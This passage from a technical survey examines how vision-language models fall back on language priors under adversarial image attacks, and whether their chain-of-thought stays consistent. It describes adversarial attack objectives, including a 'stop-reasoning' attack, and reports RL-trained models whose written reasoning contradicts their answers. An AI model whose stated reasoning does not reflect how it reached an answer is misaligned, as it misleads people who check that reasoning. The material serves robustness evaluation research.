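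Chance accounts for a good part of the matches between models' wrong answers with and without the image. Most questions have four options, so two unrelated wrong answers match about a third of the time. The models' average accuracy without the image was 51.47%. If it were the same on the questions they got wrong with the image, chance matches would make up about 16% of those errors (0.4853/3). Those questions are probably harder than average, and if the models always got them wrong without the image too, the figure would rise to 33%. The average match rate of 41.95% is above this range, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate is barely above 33%.

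Dang and colleagues describe these errors as consistent with the model ignoring the visual evidence, but some could have another cause. A student who has learned the wrong formula may study the diagram carefully and still choose the same wrong option as they would without it. Replacing the diagram with one that requires a different answer would help to tell the two causes apart, because a model that uses the diagram should change its choice at least sometimes.

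Sticky-prior errors make up a larger share of Gemini 3 Pro's errors than of any other model's, but Gemini 3 Pro makes the fewest of them, on 5.54% of all questions. A model can have a high share because it makes few other errors. The fallback rate can mislead in the same way, so it should always appear next to the number of flips.

The two measures cover different failures. In a sticky-prior error, the model keeps its blind answer when it is shown the image. In a fallback, the model changes its answer when shown the original image but returns to its blind answer when the image is attacked. An evaluator who has all three answers can report both measures.

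### Encoder-only attacks and ScienceQA

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, attacked only the vision encoders of LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, without using the language models' gradients. In one case, the attack severely disrupted the encoder but hardly changed the model's answers.

In one test, each model wrote a short description of a COCO photograph, and a text encoder searched the dataset's captions for the closest match. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the share of descriptions matched to one of the photograph's own captions fell from 36.58% to 13.1% for LLaVA, and from 37.82% to 1.9% for InstructBLIP. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same kind of attack cut the encoders' accuracy to below 1%, but the models' accuracy fell by less than 7%.

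These two ScienceQA figures measure different abilities. The encoder had to match each image to a caption that LLaVA had written for it, and the attack directly targeted that match. The models had to choose among a few answers to a science question. Retrieval is also close to impossible without the image, because the request "Describe this image in a short sentence" provides no information about which photograph it is, while a science question can often provide much more.

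Cui and colleagues conjecture that an attack does less harm when the question concerns something other than the attacked content. In one of their examples, the attack moved a photograph of two sheep away from the text "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA then answered wrongly about the main subject but correctly about other parts of the scene. They also conjecture that written context, such as the background text in many ScienceQA questions, makes models more robust.

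Both conjectures are plausible, but the second may mean that the model relies on something other than the image. If the context and options are enough to find the answer, the model can stay correct however badly the attack damages the picture. Measuring each model's accuracy on the same ScienceQA questions, with the same text but no image, would settle this. An attack that only erased the visual information would lower accuracy to that text-only level. Erasure could therefore explain a relative drop of less than 7% only if text-only accuracy were at least 93% of clean accuracy. If text-only accuracy were much lower, some useful visual information must have survived the attack, which would support the first conjecture.

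On VMMU's exam questions, the five proprietary models kept about 71% of their usual accuracy when given the written questions and options without the pictures, even though Dang and colleagues had judged that 93% of the questions required the picture. Accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model withstood an attack on its vision. The VMMU result can't replace the missing figure for ScienceQA, because the questions and models differ.

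### How visual evidence and priors combine

A model can fall back on its language prior gradually, without switching to a different way of answering, as the visual evidence becomes too weak to outweigh the unchanged prior.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this idea with 2,765 questions, each paired with an image that supported one answer and a text passage that supported another. They blurred the image to six degrees, including none, and replaced between none and all of the passage's words with random ones. For each of the 36 combinations, they measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer, s_J, and modelled it as

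$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here π₀ is the language prior, the log-odds from the question alone. The term e_T is how far the passage, shown alone, moves the log-odds away from π₀, and e_V is the same measure for the image. The weights β_T and β_V let a model count one source more heavily than the other.

The researchers fitted the weights using only cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers when both were degraded. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation for three of the four models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows whichever source is more decisive did much worse, so the models seem to combine evidence from both sources. The weights predicted answers almost as well when the researchers blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it.

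A model may prefer text because the text provides stronger evidence or because the model gives textual evidence more weight. With clean inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, probably because a passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave more weight to visual evidence, but could still favor the text because its evidence was stronger.

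The same arithmetic suggests a finer test of fallback than counting answers. For the green banana, let s be the log-odds of "green" against "yellow". Subtracting the blind log-odds from s leaves the contribution of the image. These probabilities are invented:

| Input | P("green") | P("yellow") | Log-odds | Contribution of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 | None |
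| Clean image | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 4.97 |
| First attack | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | 0.13 |
| Second attack | 0.01 | 0.95 | −4.55 | −2.47 |

Both attacks change the answer to "yellow", and both count towards the fallback rate. The first merely removes the visual evidence. The second creates false evidence for a yellow banana, so calling it a fallback would be misleading. (Contrastive decoding, one of the remedies for prior-driven answers, relies on a similar comparison.)

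This test is not yet established, because Barua and colleagues studied blur and occlusion rather than adversarial perturbations and did not vary the prior independently of the evidence. When they let the prior's weight vary, it was close to 1, or full weight, for three models but only 0.53–0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B, so subtracting all of π₀ may overcorrect for that model.

### Which questions a prior can answer

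The language prior helps more with some types of question than others. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, sorted questions from GQA, a dataset that breaks each question into steps, by the operation involved. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 questions per operation, then replaced the images with plain grey or random noise. The model kept 66.4% of its original accuracy on "filter" questions, such as "Is the bottle that is made of glass open or closed?", and 51.1% on "choose" questions, such as "Is the chain black or yellow?". It kept 43.3% on questions that verify a fact and 32.0% on questions about how objects relate to each other.

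Gupta and colleagues conclude that language priors dominate the filter and choose questions, but these percentages aren't corrected for guessing. The model scored 89.4% on choose questions with the image, so keeping 51.1% of that means about 46% accuracy, no better than picking one of the two named options at random. Accuracy on filter questions works out to about 60%. Relation questions kept the smallest share, which leaves about 14% accuracy, but many of them are open-ended, so guessing would rarely succeed. Correcting for chance could change the ranking considerably.

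Their second test is better evidence. At each layer of the language model, they replaced the visual tokens covering the relevant object with the average visual token, and measured how far the correct answer's log-probability fell. The largest fall averaged between 0.2 and 0.3 for filter and choose questions, compared with roughly 0.9 to 1.1 for correct answers to the other types of question. The model therefore seems to depend less on the object for filter and choose questions, though it may still get visual information about the object from neighbouring tokens.

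The pattern also varies between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same interventions had modest but significant effects on choose questions. An evaluator should therefore measure fallback by question type for each model rather than assume that the types most affected in Qwen will also be the most affected elsewhere.

### Perceiving the evidence and answering from the prior

A model may also detect what is in the image and still give the answer that the wording suggests. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using a word-completion task related to VQA. One photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach. The model has to fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the text alone suggests "volleyball".

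The researchers also asked simple questions about the image: whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer. A model that answers all of these correctly but still completes the sentence with "volleyball" seems to have detected the visual evidence without using it.

Such cases were uncommon. When all the perception answers were correct, the five models completed between 89.9% and 98.3% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the language prior was very strong. A prior counted as very strong when the text-only model gave its own wrong word at least 99% of the combined probability of that word and the correct one. The difference is within sampling error for four models and just outside it for the fifth, OneVision-1.5-4B, where it is based on 43 and 99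 cases. Accuracy was lower for all five models, but they answered overlapping questions, so these are not independent tests.

Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing the scene described, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". This sometimes corrected the final word while the perception answers stayed the same. They selected the pairs to show that the effect can occur, so the pairs don't show how often it does.

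In most of the biased cases, the models had already misperceived the image. The four models with published figures correctly rejected the misleading descriptions in only 16–30% of these cases, compared with 53–61% of the cases where they used the image to correct their text-only answers. A model that agrees that the women are playing volleyball has not fully perceived the scene, but the prior could have influenced that answer too, because the question mentions women and volleyball.

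Similar questions could help diagnose why an answer flips under attack. If the model's answer changes from "green" to "yellow", the evaluator can ask "Is the banana green?" about the same attacked image. A "yes" suggests that some correct evidence survived. But the attack targeted only the first question, and Zhang and colleagues found with InstructBLIP that such damage spreads only partly to other questions. A fair test would target both questions together.

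### Does the language decoder provide the resistance?

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that resistance to attack comes largely from the language decoder's prior rather than the vision encoder. If so, replacing the encoder would address the wrong part of the model.

Researchers attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 COCO photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255, trying to make it produce the caption "A coconut." The attack targeted the encoder alone for 500 steps, then the whole captioning process for another 500. In the second stage, they gave the model the preceding words of the target caption (teacher forcing). They report that the loss on the target could fall almost to zero while the model still described the photograph correctly when generating a caption without those words.

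They then tracked the rank of the token "coconut" among the vocabulary's 152,064 tokens. They sorted the images into three groups by encoder-stage loss and by whether "coconut" appeared in the output. A negative change in the table means the attack moved "coconut" closer to the top.

| Group | Images | Change in rank where vision enters the language model | Change in rank at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
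| Low encoder loss, "coconut" in the output | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Low encoder loss, no "coconut" | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| High encoder loss ("resistant") | 50 of 153 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

The last row is the main evidence for the claim. The attack moved the visual representation towards "coconut", but by the last layer that token ranked lower than it did with the clean image. Arokiaraj and colleagues interpret this as the decoder suppressing the false signal.

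However, they define the resistant group as the images on which the encoder attack failed, so its resistance can't show that the encoder is unimportant. The nine images in the middle row are a better test, since the encoder attack succeeded on them but the output didn't mention coconuts. For those images, the last layer moved towards "coconut" almost as far as it did in the first group, so the suppression is missing from the group that best tests the theory.

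Another result suggests a measurement fault. Once the word "A" was in place, "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 images, both clean and attacked. The researchers call this an architectural constant, but photographs of a bird and a truck should give at least slightly different ranks if the image affects the calculation at all. The rank would be identical if the image never reached that calculation, or if the program reused one stored result.

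The rank also conflicts with the near-zero loss. A token ranked 3,488th can have a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least about 8.2. Averaged over the caption's three tokens, the loss would be at least 2.7 even if the other two had zero loss. The average therefore can't be hiding one failed token, and the two measurements can't describe the same computation.

The study's authors also acknowledge that it covers only one model and one target caption, and that its evidence about the layers is correlational. The attack may also have been too weak. In targeted tests by Malik and colleagues, 10,000 steps brought the success rate close to 100% against LLaVA with standard CLIP, at half the budget or less. The two models differ, but a failure after 1,000 steps is not good evidence that the decoder would resist a longer search.

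Experiments that change the encoder, however, suggest that the decoder does not determine most of the outcome. In LLaVA, replacing standard CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L raised average VQA accuracy under APGD-Ensemble from 0% to 25.9%, while the language model's architecture and training procedure stayed essentially the same.

Malik and colleagues also compared the visual features of clean and attacked images after the projector. With standard CLIP, the cosine similarity was 0.53. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning, it was about 0.95, so the language model received nearly the same features as it did for the clean image. Some of that stability may come from the projector, which the adversarial tuning also changed.

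The decoder still has some influence, since the same tuning raised accuracy under APGD-Ensemble by another 4.3 points with the encoder frozen. The decoder's prior can also protect an answer when an attack weakens the visual evidence without reversing it, as the Bayesian account implies. But *Corrupted but Correct* does not establish that this protection is the main source of robustness.

### Do robust encoders reduce fallback?

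A robust encoder preserves more correct answers under attack, which should reduce the number of fallbacks. The fallback rate could still rise if an attacker can erase evidence from the encoder but can't easily create false evidence, because a larger share of the remaining flips would then be to the blind answer.

Suppose two encoders are each tested on 500 questions whose clean and blind answers differ (the numbers are again invented). With the standard encoder, the attack changes 480 answers, 120 of them to the blind answer. With the robust encoder, it changes 200 answers, 100 of them to the blind answer. The robust encoder has fewer fallbacks but a higher fallback rate (50% compared with 25%), so a fair summary would include both the count and the rate.

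Object-hallucination tests provide only indirect evidence. Malik and colleagues tested their models on POPE's yes/no questions, separately from their attacks, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. Standard CLIP had the highest mean F1, so robust training did not improve this kind of grounding and may have weakened it slightly.

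This doesn't show that robust encoders increase fallback. POPE questions have only two possible answers, so a flipped answer is weak evidence of what caused the flip. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests with a black image, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" every time. If a model defaults to "no" in this way, fallback on POPE would make it miss objects rather than hallucinate them. F1 combines the two errors, so detecting fallback would also require the share of "yes" answers for clean, attacked and blank images separately.

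There does not seem to be a published comparison of fallback rates between standard and robust encoders under the same attack. The experiment would be fairly simple to add to an existing robustness evaluation:

1. Train LLaVA-1.5 in the same way around standard CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L, at the same image resolution. Ideally, include a standard encoder trained on the same web data as AdvXLCLIP-L.
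2. Choose questions with many possible answers, including as many as possible where the picture contradicts the usual answer, such as photographs of green bananas.
3. Record each model's clean answers twice, its blind answers with several replacement images, and its answers under random noise.
4. Attack every model with the same staged attack, adapted to use the clean answer as the label. Fix in advance which answer to keep if several attempts succeed. Add a feature attack for comparison.
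5. Report the number of flips, the fallback rate, the chance rate from shuffling, and fallbacks as a share of all the questions with different clean and blind answers.

The attack will not flip every model's answers on the same questions, and the models' blind answers may differ because each language model was trained with a different encoder. A second comparison should therefore use only questions on which all the models share the same clean answer and the same blind answer, and on which the attack flips every model's answer. Comparing the encoders at perturbation budgets that flip equal shares of the answers would also help, since a budget of 8/255 may overwhelm one encoder and barely affect another.

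The usual sample of 500 questions is probably too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fallback rates of 40% and 50%, the experiment would need nearly 400 flipped answers per encoder. If a robust encoder's answers flip on 40% of eligible questions, that requires almost 1,000 eligible questions. The initial sample would have to be much larger, because the evaluator removes questions whose clean and blind answers agree.

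## Checking whether the reasoning stays consistent

Many newer vision-language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Besides grading the answer, an evaluator can then separately check whether the reasoning supports that answer, whether it matches the image, and whether it stays the same when an attacker perturbs the image.

Suppose that on the clean photograph of the ripe banana, a model writes "The fruit is a banana with a yellow peel" and answers "yellow". Here are four invented outputs that the same model might produce under attack:

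| Reasoning under attack | Answer | Supports the answer | Matches the image | Same as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fruit is a banana with a yellow peel. | yellow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fruit is a lemon, and lemons are yellow. | yellow | Yes | No | No |
| The fruit is a banana with a green peel. | yellow | No | No | No |
| The fruit is a banana with a yellow peel. | green | No | Yes | Yes |

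The first three outputs count equally as successes when scored by accuracy. The second answer stayed correct only because lemons are the same colour as ripe bananas. In the third, the model may have fallen back on the language prior, and its reasoning still contains the false visual evidence. In the fourth, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer did not.

None of these checks shows how the model reached its answer, since the written reasoning may have played no part in it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, make this point about their own "faithfulness" measure, which tests only whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Other papers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the image.

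### Scoring each check

To test whether the reasoning supports the answer, an evaluator can give both to another language model and ask whether they reach the same conclusion. The judge doesn't need the image. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge, then repeated the test with two other models. All three agreed on 89–94% of outputs, depending on the benchmark. This agreement is reassuring, but judges can make the same mistakes, and the judgments were only informally compared with human reading.

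Checking the reasoning against the image is harder. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, split each reasoning step into separate claims and look for each one in the visual input with object detectors and similar tools. Their step grounding rate is

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{verified claims in step } i}{\text{all claims in step } i}$$

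where N is the number of steps. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of steps with at least one unsupported claim. If a model's only step claims that there is a banana, that it is in a bowl and that its peel is green, the grounding rate is 67% and the hallucination rate is 100%. The grounding rate looks fairly good even though the one false claim is the one that matters, so the evaluator should score the claim that decides the answer separately.

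Rahman and colleagues worked with videos and navigation tasks, but their scoring would also suit single images. In one test, moving key objects in video clips lowered the accuracy of VideoChat, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 10.7 points and its grounding rate by 16.4 points. The drop in accuracy therefore understated the damage to the reasoning.

Their automatic labels agreed with human ones 86% of the time on a sample of 120 steps. The verifier couldn't check another 14.2% of steps, and the main scores leave those out. (One of the eight models was CLIP-ViL, which has no large language model, and it is unclear how it wrote reasoning steps at all.)

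A perturbation that fools the model may also fool a detector or judge that looks at the attacked image, so the evaluator should check the reasoning against the original photograph. The correct description is the same for both images, since a small perturbation doesn't change what a person sees. Even with the original photograph, a vision-language judge may approve "yellow" for a green banana, because it has language priors too.

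For the third check, many evaluators compare the reasoning before and after the change with a text-similarity score. Jaccard similarity, for example, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The peel is yellow" and "The peel is green" share three words out of five and score 0.6. "The peel is yellow" and "Its skin looks yellow" share one word out of seven and score 0.14. The contradiction therefore scores higher than the paraphrase.

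Comparing sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector, handles paraphrases better but can still miss a decisive word. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, compared a model's reasoning with and without a distracting text hint. These are the average similarities for the reasoning model VL-Rethinker:

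| Similarity measure | Answer stayed correct | Answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.924 | 0.891 |
| Jaccard | 0.667 | 0.564 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.686 | 0.544 |

The reasoning changed more when the answer became wrong, but the gap in cosine similarity is only 0.03. That is too small to identify individual failures unless the scores hardly vary within each group. A better method is to extract the claims from both texts and compare those, so that two descriptions of a yellow banana match even if the model words them differently.

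The stability check needs the same controls as the flip rate, because a model may reword its reasoning for no important reason. A high stability score also doesn't rule out failures under attack. *MM-R³* (2024) separates consistency, measured as an average over input changes, from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case.

### Attacking the answer, the reasoning or the decision to reason

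Research on reasoning under attack starts with Wang, Han and colleagues' *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (2024). They used three PGD attacks on multiple-choice questions to test whether writing out the reasoning makes a model harder to fool.

The answer attack raises the loss on the letter of the model's chosen option and ignores the reasoning:

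$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = \text{CE}\big(g(t_{\text{adv}}),\, g(t_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here t_clean and t_adv are the model's outputs for the clean and attacked images, g extracts the answer letter, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The rationale attack adds a term that pushes the reasoning, r, away from the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rsn}} = \text{KL}(r_{\text{adv}},\, r_{\text{clean}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$$

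KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The stop-reasoning attack tries to make the model skip its reasoning and begin at once with a fixed template, t_tar, such as "The answer is":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = -\text{CE}(t_{\text{adv}},\, t_{\text{tar}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$$

The minus sign makes the template more likely as the attacker raises the total.

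The attacks ran for up to 200 steps with a budget of 16, presumably 16/255, which is twice the largest budget in the encoder comparisons. The researchers kept only questions that each model answered correctly with reasoning, so accuracy with reasoning is 100% before any attack.

| Dataset and model | Direct answer: clean | Direct answer: answer attack | With reasoning: answer attack | With reasoning: rationale attack | With reasoning: stop-reasoning attack |
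|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.21% | 0.74% | 36.22% | 21.88% | 12.02% |
| A-OKVQA, MiniGPT4-7B | 61.38% | 0.76% | 16.06% | 29.06% | 2.87% |
| A-OKVQA, OpenFlamingo-9B | 34.80% | 3.52% | 11.14% | 10.79% | 4.95% |
| ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.17% | 1.13% | 56.96% | 49.27% | 22.39% |
| ScienceQA, MiniGPT4-7B | 66.28% | 1.17% | 31.51% | 44.40% | 11.20% |
| ScienceQA, OpenFlamingo-9B | 34.55% | 3.66% | 34.73% | 28.87% | 20.04% |

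Wang, Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds only marginal robustness. Under the same answer attack, LLaVA's accuracy on A-OKVQA rises from under 1% without reasoning to 36% with it, but an attacker can choose the most effective method, and the stop-reasoning attack removes most of that gain. For OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA, reasoning added hardly any robustness. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 34.80% to 3.52%, about a tenth of the original, and with reasoning it also kept about a tenth.

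The true benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the attack uses a shortcut when the model reasons. Having the model write a full output at every step would take too long, so the program feeds in the text of an earlier output, reads off the probabilities for each next token, and refreshes that text every ten steps. It stops as soon as the answer letter is wrong. The model then writes its own new output, and if that output contains the right answer, the question counts as a survival and the program doesn't attack it again.

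This favours the models with reasoning. The attack may have found an image that changes the answer letter after one particular piece of reasoning, while the model then writes different reasoning. This mismatch is unlikely when a model answers directly.

Other results also suggest that the search was weak. The rationale attack includes the whole answer loss, yet it was less effective than the answer attack on MiniGPT4. Under the answer attack, MiniGPT4's accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 25.55% to 31.51% when the budget increased from 8 to 16, although a larger budget should only help the attacker. As far as the studies here show, no one has published a test of reasoning models with anything like APGD-Ensemble's repeated attempts.

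### What happened to the reasoning

When the answer attack succeeded, the reasoning usually changed too, although the attack didn't target it. It changed in all successful cases for MiniGPT4, 97.89% for LLaVA and 84.25% for OpenFlamingo. In the other 15.75% of OpenFlamingo's cases, the reasoning stayed the same but the answer became wrong, as in the fourth banana output.

These figures count any change in the reasoning, important or not. Wang, Han and colleagues examined 100 outputs per model under the rationale attack and separated changes to words crucial for the answer from trivial changes. Successful attacks had mostly changed a crucial word, and the answer usually stayed correct when the changes were trivial. This suggests that the answer depends to some extent on the written reasoning, though the perturbed image could also have changed both independently.

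In one example, a model under attack described a photograph of a panda as a "black and white photograph of a bison" and answered "bison". The reasoning is false but fully supports the answer, so a judge that only compared the two would find nothing wrong. High agreement between reasoning and answer therefore doesn't show that a model has withstood an attack.

After the stop-reasoning attack, MiniGPT4 still wrote out its reasoning on only 5.35% of the A-OKVQA questions. Scoring only the outputs that contain reasoning excludes the worst failures and makes the model look more consistent than it is, so missing reasoning needs its own category.

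### When the reasoning includes a crop of the image

Some models reason with pictures as well as text. VisCoT, for example, first predicts a box around the part of the image that matters for the question, then crops that part and answers from both the crop and the whole image. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisCoT-7B with and without this step.

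The experiments used four datasets, covering birds, receipts, documents and photographs containing text. The images were changed in 12 ways: eight ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, and four gradient attacks, each at five strengths. Accuracy under perturbation was higher with the crop in 79 of 96 comparisons, but the relative drop from clean accuracy was also larger with the crop in 70. The average relative drop was 26.3% with the crop and 18.6% without it.

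"More fragile" here means a larger relative drop in accuracy, not a lower final score. Under PGD, LLaVA's accuracy on TextCaps fell from 52.0% to 19.0% without the crop and from 61.6% to 19.0% with it. The relative drop is larger with the crop because accuracy on clean images was higher. Accuracy under attack was the same, so a user who cares about the number of correct answers would still choose the crop.

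The samples also look small. All the accuracies on the bird dataset are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 images, so LLaVA's improvement from 58% to 64% under noise would be three more correct answers. On receipts, LLaVA without the crop scored only 9% on clean images, so its 78% relative drop was a fall to 2%.

The predicted box is useful because an evaluator can check it without a language model. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU):

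$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area shared by the predicted and correct boxes}}{\text{total area covered by either box}}$$

Xu, Wang and colleagues found that the more the perturbations reduced IoU, the more accuracy dropped. They conclude that errors in the box carry over into the answer. This is plausible, but severe damage to an image would lower both IoU and accuracy even if the answer didn't depend on the box. Giving the model the correct box for the damaged image would separate the two explanations.

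All four attacks targeted only the vision encoder, and none tried to move the box or change the answer directly, so the accuracies are probably well above the worst case. The closest equivalent of the rationale attack would be one that pushed the box towards an irrelevant part of the image.

### Reasoning models under corruption and distraction

Newer reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through extra training, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, compared such models with their base models. Five of the reasoning models are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a sixth is the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

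The first test applied 20 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to images from eight benchmarks. On the six general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 84.5% of its accuracy on clean images, and its five reasoning versions kept between 81.6% and 84.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 86.3% and its Thinking version 83.4%. When a base model and its reasoning version both answered a question correctly on the clean image, their answers to the corrupted version were either both right or both wrong 91.1% of the time on average. Extra reasoning training seems to leave this kind of robustness roughly unchanged.

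Their second test, Distract-Bench, adds true but irrelevant information to a clear image. In one example that guided the edits, the question is which group of cats matches a description. The edit is a red oval around a wrong option, with the label "Five Cats". That group does contain five cats, but it doesn't fit the rest of the description. People checked all 506 edited images to make sure the correct answer hadn't changed. The researchers added GPT-4o and GPT-5 for this test, bringing the total to ten models.

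| Model | Clean | With distraction | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Its five reasoning versions | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than their base models. The differences are modest (for Qwen3-VL, about 14 images out of 506), and five of the six comparisons use the same base model. But the base models had no such advantage when the researchers corrupted the same 506 images, so the result is less likely to be an accident of which images were sampled. Calling a red oval around a wrong option "irrelevant" also understates how strong a hint it is, since people often circle the right answer.

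Sun and colleagues then counted how often the output mentioned the added item. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned it in 67.7% of its wrong answers and 32.2% of its correct ones, and every other model showed the same pattern. They take this as evidence that the distraction enters the reasoning and leads to the error. That may often happen, but a mention doesn't prove that the item caused the error, because a model may write more about everything in the picture when a question is hard. The count also includes outputs that mention the item but dismiss it.

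Their "harmful reference rate", the share of all outputs that both mention the item and are wrong, is higher for every reasoning model than for its base model. This number can also mislead. Vision-R1's rate is higher than its base model's (11.1% compared with 8.9%) only because it makes more mistakes. It mentions the item in a slightly smaller share of its wrong answers (32.6% compared with 33.8%).

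Liu, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with I-ScienceQA, which adds unrelated images or text to science questions. Unrelated text usually did more harm than unrelated images. VL-Rethinker lost 5.75 points when the researchers added a text hint to questions that had none, and gained 0.30 when they added an unrelated image. When they inserted a distracting image next to the original, its accuracy rose from 82.75% to 88.90%. An irrelevant picture shouldn't make a science question easier, so the change in format may have affected the score.

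The similarity scores reported earlier for VL-Rethinker come from tests with text hints, so they don't show how much its reasoning changes when the image changes. They may also come from a different sample than the main results. In the published breakdown, 89.67% of answers stay correct, but the main results give an accuracy of 82.30% with the hints.

### Reasoning and answers after reinforcement learning

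Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a gap between models' written reasoning and their answers. They add misleading text and leave the images unchanged. In one condition, a false caption comes before the question. In another, the model has to continue reasoning that opens with a false claim, such as that an object faces the camera when it doesn't. They tested five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, mainly on questions about spatial relations.

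Both kinds of text lowered accuracy substantially. When models answered correctly after a false opening thought, many of their answers contradicted the reasoning before them. The models that lost the least accuracy were also the most inconsistent, even without misleading text.

Ignoring the false thought isn't obviously bad behaviour, since the researchers planted it and a model that ignores it gets the question right. Ideally, the model would correct the thought in writing before answering. An inconsistent output leaves the thought uncorrected, which will mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer.

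A simpler test in the same paper suggests that these models often don't need the reasoning. The researchers replaced the reasoning with an empty remark so the model would answer straight away. Accuracy changed by −2.3 to +6.2 points across the five models and five benchmarks. The largest gain was for SpaceR on questions that need several steps, where reasoning should have helped most.

SpaceR also shows that a model can be both robust and inconsistent. The probability it gave to the correct option under the normal prompt strongly predicted whether it would still answer correctly after a false opening thought. When a question it still got right was compared with one it then got wrong, the first had the higher probability about 94% of the time. The figure was 64% for Vision-R1, which more often followed the false thought to a wrong answer. SpaceR's answers therefore seem to depend more on what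 it had already worked out from the image and question than on the text in its reasoning.

To see where the gap comes from, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model earned a small reward for using the right format and a full reward only if the answer was also correct. Accuracy rose during training, while agreement between reasoning and answer declined. This makes sense because the reward didn't depend on the reasoning being right or even relevant. Training on examples with true and false captions made the model more accurate when captions were misleading, but it didn't stop the decline in agreement.

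The four closed models in the study, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, were more accurate under misleading text and much more consistent than the open models. That comparison is partly inexact because the researchers couldn't insert a false thought directly into the closed models' reasoning and had to request it in the prompt. Still, the result suggests that the problem comes from how developers trained the open models and isn't an inevitable result of reasoning.

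### Do robust encoders keep the reasoning more consistent?

No published work seems to compare reasoning consistency between robust and standard encoders. Wang, Xie and colleagues claim "superior reasoning performance" for their adversarially trained models, but better performance doesn't show that the reasoning stays the same under attack. The audit by Jia and colleagues covers classification, segmentation and VQA but does not measure written reasoning.

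Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the closest test, a small one in which they put a robust version of CLIP into LLaVA-7B and repeated their distraction tests. The model scored 0.85 points higher than with the standard encoder when they added an unrelated image, and slightly lower in the other three conditions. They measured only accuracy, not whether the reasoning stayed consistent. Robust encoders learn to resist small pixel changes, which are very different from an unrelated image, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

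Of the three checks, a robust encoder should help most with stability under attack, because the language model receives nearly the same visual features as before the attack. It has less direct influence on whether the reasoning supports the answer, since the language model writes both.

A robust encoder's effect on how well the reasoning matches the image is the hardest to predict. It should help under attack but may hurt on ordinary images. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues report that LLaVA's average POPE score was 86.27 with standard CLIP and 74.33 with Sim-CLIP. They also found that corruptions such as snow, fog and blur cut caption quality by more than half with FARE and Sim-CLIP. A model that makes more mistakes about what is in the image will probably repeat them in its reasoning.

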